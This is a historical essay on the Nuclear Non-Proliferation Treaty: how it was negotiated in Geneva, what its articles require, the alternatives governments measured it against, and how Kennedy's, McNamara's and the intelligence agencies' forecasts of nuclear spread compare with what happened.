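# What the Non-Proliferation Treaty was compared with: the alternatives its negotiators invoked

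## The treaty, its negotiators and what it was compared with

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them. Governments began signing it in 1968, it took effect in 1970, and about 190 states now belong to it. Its five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and lets inspectors check its civilian nuclear industry. In return, these members receive a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

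Whether that was a good exchange depended on what a government expected to get otherwise. American officials tended to compare the treaty with a world with many more nuclear powers (President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s). Indian and Swedish diplomats compared it with a treaty that would also have stopped the great powers from adding to their arsenals. West Germany hoped for a share in a joint NATO nuclear force, and a number of states with good physicists and growing power programmes could keep open the option of building their own weapons.

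### Why a reactor brings a state closer to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a few kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Getting that material is usually the slowest part of a weapons programme, and a civilian nuclear industry does some of the work. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. In a running reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and, after two quick radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which can sustain one. The operator can then remove the used fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Uranium enrichment raises a similar difficulty, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons.

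A state with reactors still needs a weapon design, precisely shaped explosives to set the bomb off, and an aircraft or missile to carry it. But it already has trained people and a source of plutonium, so it could build a first bomb sooner after deciding to. When President Johnson sent the treaty to the US Senate in July 1968, he predicted that by 1985 the world's civilian power stations would probably yield enough plutonium for tens of bombs every day. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a law-journal article, reproduces the passage. His estimate was for plutonium in used fuel. No one could tell from the number of reactors how many governments would separate it and build weapons.

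By the end of 1964 five states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (October 1964). According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history of the Johnson years, the United States gave Britain some restricted information once the British had built a modest force, but gave France nothing. The Soviet Union helped China at first and then stopped. A ban on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore had to cover both a state's own programme and help from an ally.

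### The committee in Geneva

The negotiations took place mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), which first met in Geneva in March 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on its membership after four months of bargaining, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result. Five seats went to NATO countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Italy) and five to the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania). The other eight went to states outside both alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France left its seat empty throughout because President de Gaulle wanted talks among nuclear powers only. With France absent and China not a member, only three of the five nuclear powers negotiated the treaty.

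Mohamed Shaker, who served on the Egyptian delegation between 1965 and 1968, gives the best inside account of the non-aligned eight. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980) describes their selection as a trade. The Soviet Union had already suggested India, Mexico and Egypt, and the United States asked for Sweden and Brazil. Burma, Ethiopia and Nigeria completed the compromise because Washington thought them less anti-Western than Ghana and Indonesia. The two governments also seem to have picked some of the eight because they might one day build bombs themselves; an Indian diplomat of the time named India, Sweden and Egypt. Because these states had a nuclear option to give up, their consent was valuable and they had reason to ask for something in return.

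The eight non-aligned delegations had little control over the text. The American and Soviet delegates were both the committee's permanent co-chairmen and their own governments' chief negotiators, and the committee's rules did not provide for votes. When Canada proposed in 1966 that the members meet every week or two to build a common draft, the co-chairmen ignored the idea. India had given both of them its own text in 1964 and learned many months later that they preferred to discuss the matter between themselves. Shaker stresses that the eight nevertheless got several amendments into the final draft and obtained official interpretations of clauses they could not change. They sometimes acted together, but after August 1967 their views differed too much for them to write joint papers.

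States outside the committee also had a stake in its work. West Germany followed it so closely that some observers called the country the committee's sixth NATO member. Pakistan complained at the General Assembly in 1965 that only eighteen countries could take part in a matter that concerned many others, some of them more than it concerned the members.

### From the Irish resolution to a treaty in force

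Ireland came up with the idea of a treaty and began to press for one at the UN in 1958. Its early supporters were concerned with a different danger from the one people now associate with the NPT. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching notes, says that experts in the late 1950s worried about American weapons going to West Germany and other NATO allies under "dual key" arrangements, in which the ally and the United States would each hold one of the keys needed to fire. The experts gave little thought to the sale of nuclear materials and equipment. In 1961 the General Assembly adopted the Irish resolution, with American and Soviet support. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire them.

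Four years later the superpowers produced rival drafts, the American one in Geneva on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet one at the General Assembly on 24 September. They disagreed about sharing nuclear weapons with allies. The American draft prohibited the transfer of weapons into the *national* control of a non-nuclear state, which left room for the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet under joint ownership. The Soviet draft also prohibited transfers to groups of states, and was meant to block the fleet. The deadlock lasted until the autumn of 1966, when the Americans were ready to accept a text that ruled the fleet out, provided they did not have to renounce it in public. By December the two sides had tentative wording for the first two articles.

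On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), with the article on inspections still blank. Revisions followed in January and March 1968. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it.

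### What the articles require

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available in full from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has a preamble and eleven articles, six of which matter for the comparisons.

- **Article I:** nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone at all, and may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
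- **Article II:** non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them.
- **Article III:** non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material, and every party demands safeguards on what it exports to such states.
- **Article IV:** all parties keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy, within the limits of Articles I and II, and undertake to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible.
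- **Article VI:** every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.
- **Article X:** a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a conference after 25 years decides how long the treaty will continue.

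Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date limits the category to five states, so a state that tested later could not gain the same privileged status.

The duties also differ in kind. Articles I to III prohibit or require particular acts, and inspectors can check many of them. Article VI, included because non-aligned states and others pressed for it, specifies no weapons, numbers or deadline. Article X, whose terms several allied governments also contested, lets a state decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger.

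### Counterfactuals, baselines and an invented example

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, without the treaty. It is a factual claim, even if nobody can check it directly. A baseline is the alternative against which someone measures the treaty's benefits and drawbacks. People often use a counterfactual as their baseline, but a delegate can also measure the NPT against an ideal treaty without supposing that the ideal treaty would otherwise have come about.

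In this invented example, a government scores four outcomes by how good each would be for its own country. A world of 20 nuclear powers gets 0, the treaty on offer gets 5, and keeping its own option to build a bomb while the others sign gets 6. The best outcome, at 8, is a treaty that adds a comprehensive test ban (no test explosions, even underground) and a cut-off (no more production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons).

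| Baseline | Its score | Value of the treaty on offer (5) against it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nuclear powers | 0 | +5 |
| Own option kept, others sign | 6 | −1 |
| Treaty with test ban and cut-off | 8 | −3 |

Two delegates can accept every number in the table, yet one can honestly report home that the treaty leaves the country 5 points better off and the other that it leaves the country 3 points worse off. More intelligence about foreign reactors would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about which alternative in the table to compare the treaty with.

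Facts matter again when the government has to decide. Suppose that if it stays out, the others sign anyway with probability *p*, and that otherwise the treaty collapses and the world of 20 follows, which is worth 0. Staying out is then worth 6*p* on average, which is more than the 5 from signing only if *p* is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. A small country that nobody is watching might reasonably think *p* was that high, but a large one with nervous neighbours could not. Nor can every state get the 6, because if they all wait for the others to sign, nobody signs and they all get 0.

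Similar reasoning applies to holding out for the better treaty. If a failed attempt would also wreck the treaty on offer, holding out is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above five-eighths, but any chance of success makes it worthwhile if the treaty on offer will still be there afterwards. A sponsor who wants signatures therefore has good reason to insist that time is short.

Real governments had no such table, but they did start from different baselines. A short explainer on the non-proliferation regime by the Fiker Institute (2025) suggests that the great powers mainly feared instability, since each new nuclear state could drag them into a regional war, while many non-nuclear states wanted assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb. If that is right, the baselines did not divide neatly between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, because a non-nuclear state worried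 about a neighbour could share Washington's baseline and still resent the treaty's terms.

### Three questions that delegates ran together

The treaty can be compared with three things: what is likely to happen without it, what else governments could agree on, and what a fair treaty would contain. The first comparison requires a forecast, which events can prove wrong. The second depends on what the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments would accept in bargaining. The third depends on how burdens should be shared, which no forecast can settle. A treaty may be unfair and still be better than any available alternative.

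In the dispute over inspections, the two sides talked past each other. Many non-nuclear governments, and Canada in particular among the NATO allies, objected that inspectors would visit their reactors but not those of the nuclear powers. The Americans replied that Moscow would never admit inspectors to Soviet territory. The United States and Britain later offered to open their own civilian plants voluntarily, but the Soviet Union made no such offer. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that nothing more could be done about the charge of discrimination if the treaty was to be negotiable. This was probably true, but it only explained what Moscow would sign and did not answer the complaint that the inspections were unfair.

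Arguments for a test ban mixed the questions in another way. A delegate could demand a ban because it was unjust for only the weak to accept limits, or because states would refuse to give up the bomb unless the strong accepted limits too. The second argument is a prediction, and American officials took it seriously in private. The agency's own staff thought that non-nuclear countries might well be reluctant without some restriction on the great powers' future weapons. Evidence that reluctant states would sign anyway would have refuted the prediction without affecting the argument from justice.

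Governments also did not always mean the baseline they announced. In 1967 Sweden publicly proposed parallel negotiations on non-proliferation, a test ban, a cut-off and an end to the production of chemical and biological weapons. Swedish diplomats then told the Americans privately that the other measures did not have to accompany the treaty. India, whose public position looked closer to Sweden's than it was, told the Americans that a cut-off was crucial.

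In January 1966 President Johnson sent the ENDC a seven-point programme that included a non-proliferation treaty, a comprehensive test ban, a fissile material cut-off and a freeze on missiles and bombers. Only the treaty proved negotiable, but the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admits that this was by no means evident at the start of that year. A delegate who held out for a test ban in early 1966 was not obviously asking for something unattainable. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of suspected underground tests, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had also come to oppose the ban itself, because they wanted to go on testing new warheads and missile defences. If a stronger treaty was out of reach, as American negotiators told the non-aligned states, that was partly because of the Soviet position and partly because of a choice their own government had made.

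## The forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states

The best-known forecast of nuclear spread began as an argument for a comprehensive test ban. On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for one after years of failure at Geneva. Kennedy (1963) replied in *The President's News Conference* that his hopes had dimmed, but that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection and the two sides now differed only over the number of visits. He explained why he persisted: "I am haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the upper figure, saying that a president in the 1970s might have to face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had these weapons, which he called the greatest possible danger.

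Kennedy meant a test ban when he spoke of success. He did not mention a non-proliferation treaty, and the superpowers would not produce their rival drafts of one for more than two years. He worried that a new nuclear power might test 10 or 15 devices and learn enough to build a bomb that was poor by American standards but still dreadful, with two or three times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

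He also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, as he reminded the reporters, and the military chiefs were against it. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, written that April, the chiefs argued that only an energetic test programme could keep the United States ahead, and that the Soviets could cheat with tests too small to detect. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, telling colleagues in the same month that the country ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. By that reasoning, a little undetected Soviet testing looked less dangerous than a world of 20 nuclear powers.

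### McNamara's memorandum

Kennedy did not tell the reporters where his numbers came from, but *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces them to "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", a secret memorandum that McNamara sent Kennedy on 12 February 1963. (Burr and Montford describe a copy dated four days later.) McNamara expected that eight new states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was.

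The memorandum also had a table listing the years each country would need before a first test and, in a few words, how much it wanted the bomb. These are the entries as Lavoy reproduces them, without France, which had already tested.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high |
| United Arab Republic (Egypt) | over 10 | moderate to high |
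| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China |
| Italy | 5–6 | low |
| Brazil | over 10 | low |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear |
| Australia, Belgium, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | unclear | low |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland | Soviet Union prohibits | unclear |

A country's ability to build a bomb did not match its desire for one. After China, Canada could have tested soonest, but it had almost no wish to. Egypt wanted a bomb but could not have built one within ten years. Only China, Israel and West Germany had at least moderate motivation and could have tested within the decade. McNamara's eight also included South Africa, which has no row in the table, and Australia, which had low motivation and no estimated test date.

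McNamara wrote in the memorandum that a test ban was necessary to limit the number of nuclear countries, but would not be enough by itself. Lavoy connects this remark with the partial ban that the powers signed that August, while Burr and Montford take it to refer to a comprehensive ban. Burr and Montford's reading fits better, because a comprehensive ban was still the American aim in February, when McNamara wrote the memorandum.

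McNamara did not expect every country able to build a bomb to do so in the next decade, because the programmes were expensive and other governments would object. He also did not think a ban would stop China. Beijing was unlikely to sign, and he thought Moscow was no more likely to press it to sign than Washington was to join Moscow in pressing France. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote in a paper filed with the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) that neither de Gaulle nor the Chinese would be deterred.

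Analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, writing the day after McNamara, did not expect a test ban to do much to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons. They supported it mainly because it would give other measures a better chance. They also hoped it might bring an early end to French and Chinese testing, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s and China until 1980. Advisers who wanted the ban therefore expected less from it than Kennedy's "unless we are successful" suggested.

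### What the intelligence agencies expected

Kennedy's intelligence agencies expected far fewer nuclear powers than he did. They had been forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons since well before McNamara's memorandum, in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (NIE 4-3-61, 1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, graded fourteen non-communist countries on their uranium, nuclear research, nuclear power and industry.

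The agencies then assessed separately which countries would decide to build nuclear weapons. France had already decided to, and Israel possibly had. Sweden and India might decide soon enough to have a working force before 1971. The agencies thought no other country was likely to start in the next several years. They listed half of the fourteen, including Canada and Italy, as "Unlikely Candidates", but expected many of these to develop their civilian programmes "with one eye cocked" to a later change of mind.

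NIE 4-63, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), followed on 28 June, three months after the news conference. In it, the agencies concluded that eight countries besides France and the three major nuclear powers could develop weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years. Lavoy, whose copy had the names blacked out, presumed that these were McNamara's eight. The text that the CIA released in February 2026 differs from McNamara's list only in having Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. The agencies estimated that Canada would need one to two years from a decision to a first test, Israel and Sweden two to three, West Germany and India four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six.

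The agencies believed that only China, of the eight, had started a weapons programme. They thought Israel would probably try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. The other six had kept to peaceful work, and the agencies considered each country's reasons in turn.

- **India** was unlikely to authorise a bomb while Nehru was in power, though it was building a plutonium separation plant and had a reactor that could yield enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.
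- **Japan** had a deep-rooted reluctance and would probably go on relying on American protection.
- **Sweden** kept approaching a decision and then putting it off. Its choice would depend largely on how far the weapons spread elsewhere.
- **Canada** had stayed out by choice, and all its political parties agreed on this.
- **Italy** would need a radical change in public feeling, and its voters had just moved to the left.
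- **West Germany** had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and a weapons programme would divide it at home, upset its allies and provoke the Soviet Union.

On this basis the agencies predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. But they wrote that only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept these countries, apart from China and Israel, from some kind of nuclear capability. As civilian programmes grew, more countries would come close to having a bomb, and if the restraints then failed, the number of nuclear states could rise quickly. The agencies did not estimate the probability of such a rise.

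Cost was no longer much of a barrier to building a first bomb. The CIA text puts a minimal programme, making one or two low-yield bombs a year, at $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion and $20 million to $30 million a year after that. About half of the initial sum would go on basic research facilities. If costs fell as far as McNamara thought they might, a similar programme would need $28 million to $90 million.

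A larger programme, making 15 to 30 bombs a year, would cost $600 million to $700 million before its first test, not including modern missiles or bombers. France had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it connected with weapons, and the agencies expected its strike force to take 40 to 60 per cent of the French defence budget in 1967–70. The cost therefore depended on which enemy a country wanted to deter. Israel could make do with a few bombs and ordinary aircraft, but a European country would need more than that to deter the Soviet Union, and the agencies thought most European governments would see no point in a token force.

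### A "nondiffusion agreement" in 1963

The agencies also considered what they called a nondiffusion agreement, with much the same promises as Articles I and II of the later NPT. They thought that China would almost certainly refuse, and that France would not sign unless the others recognised it as a nuclear power, and probably not even then. They also doubted that Israel would join.

The agencies still thought the agreement would be useful. It would stop the countries that signed, and its existence would inhibit some that did not by strengthening domestic opponents of the bomb. The agencies expected a comprehensive test ban to have a similar effect on opinion and to be a serious practical obstacle, since few governments would trust a weapon of their own design without testing it. A ban on atmospheric tests alone would leave the underground route open, "albeit a bumpy one".

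The agencies' prediction of which states would refuse to join mostly proved correct. China and France stayed out of the NPT until 1992, and Israel has never joined. The agencies did not list India among the likely refusers, but it has never joined either.

The agencies' low forecast limits what anyone can claim for the treaty. In June 1963 there was no NPT, and the partial test ban was still five weeks off. The agencies discussed both as proposals, but their prediction of little proliferation did not depend on either. They thought there would probably be few nuclear states in the 1970s even without a treaty, and that a treaty would make that outcome more secure.

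The agencies also did not think that the few new nuclear powers they expected would upset the world balance of power, because the new forces would be too small. They worried more about local crises, strained alliances and accidents, since a new nuclear power might be tempted to do without expensive safety devices. This judgement is milder than Kennedy's "greatest possible danger" but does not conflict with it, because Kennedy was talking about 15 to 25 nuclear powers, while the agencies said expressly that their conclusions assumed nuclear weapons would not spread widely.

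### India after the Chinese test

China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964, and the agencies finished a new estimate within days. According to the Wilson Center's page on *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), they now thought India was the only new state likely to develop nuclear weapons and still expected no widespread proliferation over the next decade. The Chinese test added one country to their estimate, whereas in McNamara's table it could have changed the motives of both India and Japan.

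NIE 4-66, of January 1966, still named India as the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. Lavoy reports that the agencies thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons within a decade, but that all three would need substantial outside help. The agencies also warned that the problem might grow because Washington and Moscow might not be ready to put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims. According to the Wilson Center's page on *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966), they also discussed a "snowball effect", in which an Indian or Israeli bomb would lead Pakistan and Egypt to want their own.

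Historians disagree about how accurate the agencies' estimates were. The Wilson Center concludes that the agencies overestimated the likelihood of an Indian bomb, which they expected within a few years, and somewhat underestimated Israel's programme. Lavoy argues that by 1966 India had been working secretly towards a bomb for more than a decade, and that it could have had nuclear explosives some years before its test of May 1974 if its government had ordered a crash programme. If he is right, the agencies correctly judged how close India was to a bomb but were wrong about when its leaders would act.

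### How capable states became armed ones

People were counting potential nuclear powers years before 1963. Officials in the late 1950s talked about the "Nth country" problem, N being the unknown number of the next state to get the bomb. *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* (1960), by William Davidon, Marvin Kalkstein and Christoph Hohenemser, surveyed the countries with enough industry and scientists to build one. According to the National Security Archive, government analysts of the time also had a list, which included France, China, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel, and they knew that many of these countries faced domestic and international constraints.

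A survey of this kind measures how soon a country could have a bomb if it decided to build one. The agencies' tables of 1961 and 1963 include the phrase "after decision" beside almost every country. McNamara's table lists the number of years without that phrase and covers whether the country would decide to build a bomb in a separate column on motivation. His headline figure was eight states that *might* have weapons by 1973, in addition to the existing four, for a total of 12.

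Kennedy's forecast of ten nuclear states by 1970 is consistent with this, but his 15 or 20 by 1975 fits only if another three to eight countries armed themselves in about two years. The only support for that in the memorandum, as Lavoy describes it, is the expected fall in costs. One can also reach Kennedy's range by adding all eighteen countries in the table to the existing four nuclear states, which gives 22. There is no evidence that anyone in the White House did that sum, but it shows how many countries of low or unknown motivation a forecaster has to include to reach the range.

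The total is much lower if the forecast accounts for motivation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a bomb by 1973 was 95 per cent for China, 70 per cent for Israel, 30 per cent each for West Germany, Sweden and India, and 10 per cent each for Japan, Australia and South Africa. The expected number of new nuclear states is the sum of these chances, 2.85, which brings the expected total to about seven when added to the four existing nuclear states. If the eight decisions were independent, the chance that all these countries would arm would be about 1 in 56,000.

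Countries' decisions to build the bomb were not independent, as McNamara noted for India and Japan. If each new bomb makes the next more likely, large totals become much more likely too. Much of the case for a high forecast therefore rested on this chain-reaction argument, and listing more capable countries could not show whether it was true.

The difference matters for anyone using the forecast as a baseline. In the previous section's invented example, a world of 20 nuclear powers scored 0 and the treaty scored 5, a gain of 5. Now suppose that without the treaty there is a 10 per cent chance of that world and a 90 per cent chance of one with seven nuclear powers, which scores 4. The alternative then scores 3.6 on average, and the gain from the treaty falls to 1.4. The treaty is still worth signing, but a government that dislikes its terms has much more reason to hold out for changes.

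### The count in 1975 and now

By 1975 there were seven nuclear states, counting the five that had tested by the end of 1964, India, and Israel, which had an undeclared arsenal. Kennedy had spoken of 15 or 20 by that year, and McNamara's eight additional countries would have brought the total to 12 by 1973. The agencies' ten-year forecast of June 1963 was the most accurate. They thought China and Israel were the countries likely to arm, which would make six nuclear states. That was the correct total in June 1973, though India tested less than a year later.

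Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the same seven, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus Pakistan and North Korea. Neither newcomer is in McNamara's table. Those omissions are not a serious fault in a ten-year forecast, but they show how much the countries of concern have changed since 1963. West Germany, Sweden, Japan, Canada, Italy and Australia, which worried Washington then, never built a bomb.

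South Africa did build nuclear weapons. Lavoy writes that it began a crash programme in 1973, made six bombs that aircraft could carry, and ended the programme in 1989 before dismantling them. NIE 4-66 was right that South Africa might want nuclear weapons but wrong that it would need substantial help to get them.

After the NPT came into force, American forecasters still worried that rich countries might build nuclear weapons. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* (1974), some contributors thought Japan might decide to do so in the early 1980s, or sooner if more countries acquired them or American guarantees lost credibility.

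### Can a warning that prompts action be wrong?

Kennedy's defenders can reply that he gave the warning so that governments would act, and they did. A forecast that helps prevent what it describes is often called self-defeating, and its failure to come true should not count against the forecaster.

The reply is only partly convincing, because Kennedy said specifically that the numbers might rise *unless* the test ban talks succeeded. They did not succeed in the sense he meant in March. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Lavoy quotes a CIA briefing from that July which described a limited ban as a political and psychological deterrent for countries other than China, France and Israel, with India as a special case. In April 1964 a committee of the government's nuclear intelligence specialists judged that the cost of testing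 underground was unlikely to deter a government that wanted the bomb. India joined the limited ban and tested underground in 1974. If Kennedy meant that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 without a comprehensive ban, he was wrong, because by then no comprehensive ban had been agreed and there were fewer than 15 nuclear powers.

A looser version is easier to defend. It holds that Kennedy was warning about what would happen if the United States did nothing, and that it in fact did a good deal: it signed the partial test ban, protected its allies, offered them a share in a joint force and eventually negotiated the NPT. Lavoy writes that non-proliferation became a top priority under President Johnson and that proliferation slowed as a result. But he gives no evidence that the policy caused the slowdown, and the agencies had forecast a slow pace before Johnson took office.

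The agencies' low forecast, however, assumed that existing restraints would continue, including American protection of Japan and German confidence that the allies would use nuclear weapons in Germany's defence. If Washington had let these lapse, the forecast would have failed too. The forecast is therefore some evidence against the claim that only a new treaty could prevent a world with 20 nuclear powers, but not against the claim that American policy as a whole made a large difference.

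The argument also fits some countries better than others. Canada had decided against the bomb before Kennedy spoke, so the warning cannot explain its abstention. Sweden is a more promising case, because the agencies expected its choice to depend largely on how far the weapons spread, and thought that lack of progress on a test ban or disarmament would increase the pressure to decide. To show that the forecast was self-defeating, a historian would have to find governments like Sweden's and trace their decisions to something the warning brought about. Statistical estimates of the NPT's own effect are a separate approach to the problem.

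Kennedy spoke only of a possibility, and the fact that it did not happen cannot prove that it was never possible. But anyone who defends his number this way cannot also claim that the world would have had 20 nuclear powers without a treaty.

### Later audits

Later reviewers have mostly found the public forecasts too high. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (Brookings Institution, 2009) examined decades of official and academic predictions and found that nuclear weapons had spread more slowly than most experts expected. Yusuf blamed this partly on alarmism and partly on neglect of countries' reasons for abstaining. In "Same As It Ever Was" (2009), the historian Francis Gavin used the record of the 1960s to dispute later claims that the world had entered a new and more dangerous nuclear age. Benoît Pelopidas argued in "The Oracles of Proliferation" (2011) that experts keep overestimating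 proliferation because they read nuclear history as a story of spread and pay too little attention to the countries that gave the bomb up or never wanted it.

These criticisms fit Kennedy's remarks much better than they fit the estimates his agencies wrote. Lavoy, who looked at the declassified estimates, calls the main conclusions of NIE 4-66 generally very insightful. He also describes a September 1985 review in which the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for NIEs, explained why things had turned out better than policymakers and analysts had feared. The main reason it gave was that governments in developing countries had weaker incentives to build the bomb than analysts once thought. The costs had also risen and the expected gains had shrunk. Lavoy adds that nuclear power had lost some appeal and that the superpowers and other suppliers had together made the non-proliferation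 regime a strong force.

The analysts of 1985, however, were counting something different. In the 1960s their predecessors had worried about advanced industrial countries and used "proliferation" to mean the spread of weapons. By the 1980s the agencies were looking only at developing countries, and they also counted the spread of sensitive materials and plants that might contribute to a bomb. India's test had also shaken the agencies' faith in safeguards, which in 1966 they had expected to catch any significant diversion. So although the analysts of 1985 thought that incentives had weakened, they were more pessimistic than their predecessors about the eventual outcome. A 1982 estimate had described further proliferation as a matter "more of when rather than if".

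## Washington's other options, from selective spread to shared forces

While the intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many countries would build the bomb, the Johnson administration had to decide which of them to oppose. It had not decided when China tested its first device in October 1964. Four months before the test, Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out to colleagues that the government had no position on whether to oppose more nuclear powers once China became one. A treaty for every country was one possible answer, but officials also considered letting friendly Asian states acquire nuclear weapons, giving allies a share in American ones, and dealing with each potential nuclear power separately.

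### Letting India or Japan arm

Earlier presidents had been willing to help some allies with nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) traces this practice, often called selective proliferation, through American archives. In 1959 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the United States might give nuclear information to allies rich enough to make the weapons, though he could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having them. Kennedy worried more about the spread of nuclear weapons, but in the winter of 1962–63 he offered Polaris missiles to both Britain and France. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, had proposed helping India build a bomb so that a friendly Asian power would have one before China did.

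The idea came back in June 1964, when Rusk asked whether anyone had seriously studied giving India nuclear weapons if China got them. That October, a committee under the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson listed helping India get the bomb among four possible policies, but rejected that option because the committee thought the United States was better off with a non-nuclear India.

Rusk was still unsure. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, he asked a meeting of senior officials on 23 November whether the country should go on opposing proliferation at all. He asked why the United States should be the one that had to use nuclear weapons against China, and suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own. McNamara doubted that either would ever have a force good enough to deter China. But he also asked whether opposing proliferation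 meant an automatic security guarantee for every country, which would be a major change of policy. An Indian bomb was attractive because it might spare the United States from having to give such a guarantee.

Despite his doubts, Rusk agreed at the same meeting that the existing policy should continue. By January 1965 he was suggesting an Asian nuclear defence community that could draw on an American stockpile. India and Japan would then have had access to nuclear weapons in a crisis without building any. Johnson had appointed a committee to study the problem, and Rusk told it that non-proliferation was "not the overriding element" in American relations with the rest of the world.

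### Sharing weapons with allies

NATO already had a plan of this kind, a jointly owned fleet called the Multilateral Force (MLF). Britain's variant, the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), would also have included Britain's strategic weapons. Rusk, his deputy George Ball, and John McCloy, the chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted to go ahead with the MLF. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted any treaty to allow nuclear sharing, and in August 1965 they advised against pursuing a treaty aggressively.

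These officials thought the fleet would keep West Germany from building a bomb. The Germans would own part of it and serve in its crews, but nobody could fire a missile without American consent. Ball argued that the United States could not make the Germans "second-class citizens", and McCloy feared that without equal standing they might in time embark on another nationalist adventure. Kennedy had considered the fleet a façade with little military value, but kept the plan because he thought it crucial to keeping Germany non-nuclear.

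The Soviet government thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. In May 1963 it proposed banning transfers of nuclear weapons to groups of states, and even "incidental access" to them. When Rusk offered safeguards in December 1964, Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, replied that the Soviet Union could not rely on assurances, locks or technical devices, because they all depended on policy, which could change.

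American plans gave him some grounds for this. Under a "European clause", a politically united Europe might one day run the fleet without an American veto. The American draft treaty of August 1965 kept that possibility open by prohibiting only an increase in the number of states or organisations with independent power to use nuclear weapons. If Britain had given all its weapons to a European force that decided by majority vote, the number would have stayed the same because the force would have replaced Britain, but West Germany would have gained a vote on whether to fire.

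Washington measured proliferation by the number of independent decision-makers, and the fleet would add none and might remove one, Britain. Moscow counted every country with any share in the weapons, so it regarded each non-nuclear member of the fleet as a new case of proliferation. The British government did not like the American wording either. Lord Chalfont, its delegate in Geneva, said publicly that it opposed any Western arrangement that removed the existing nuclear powers' veto.

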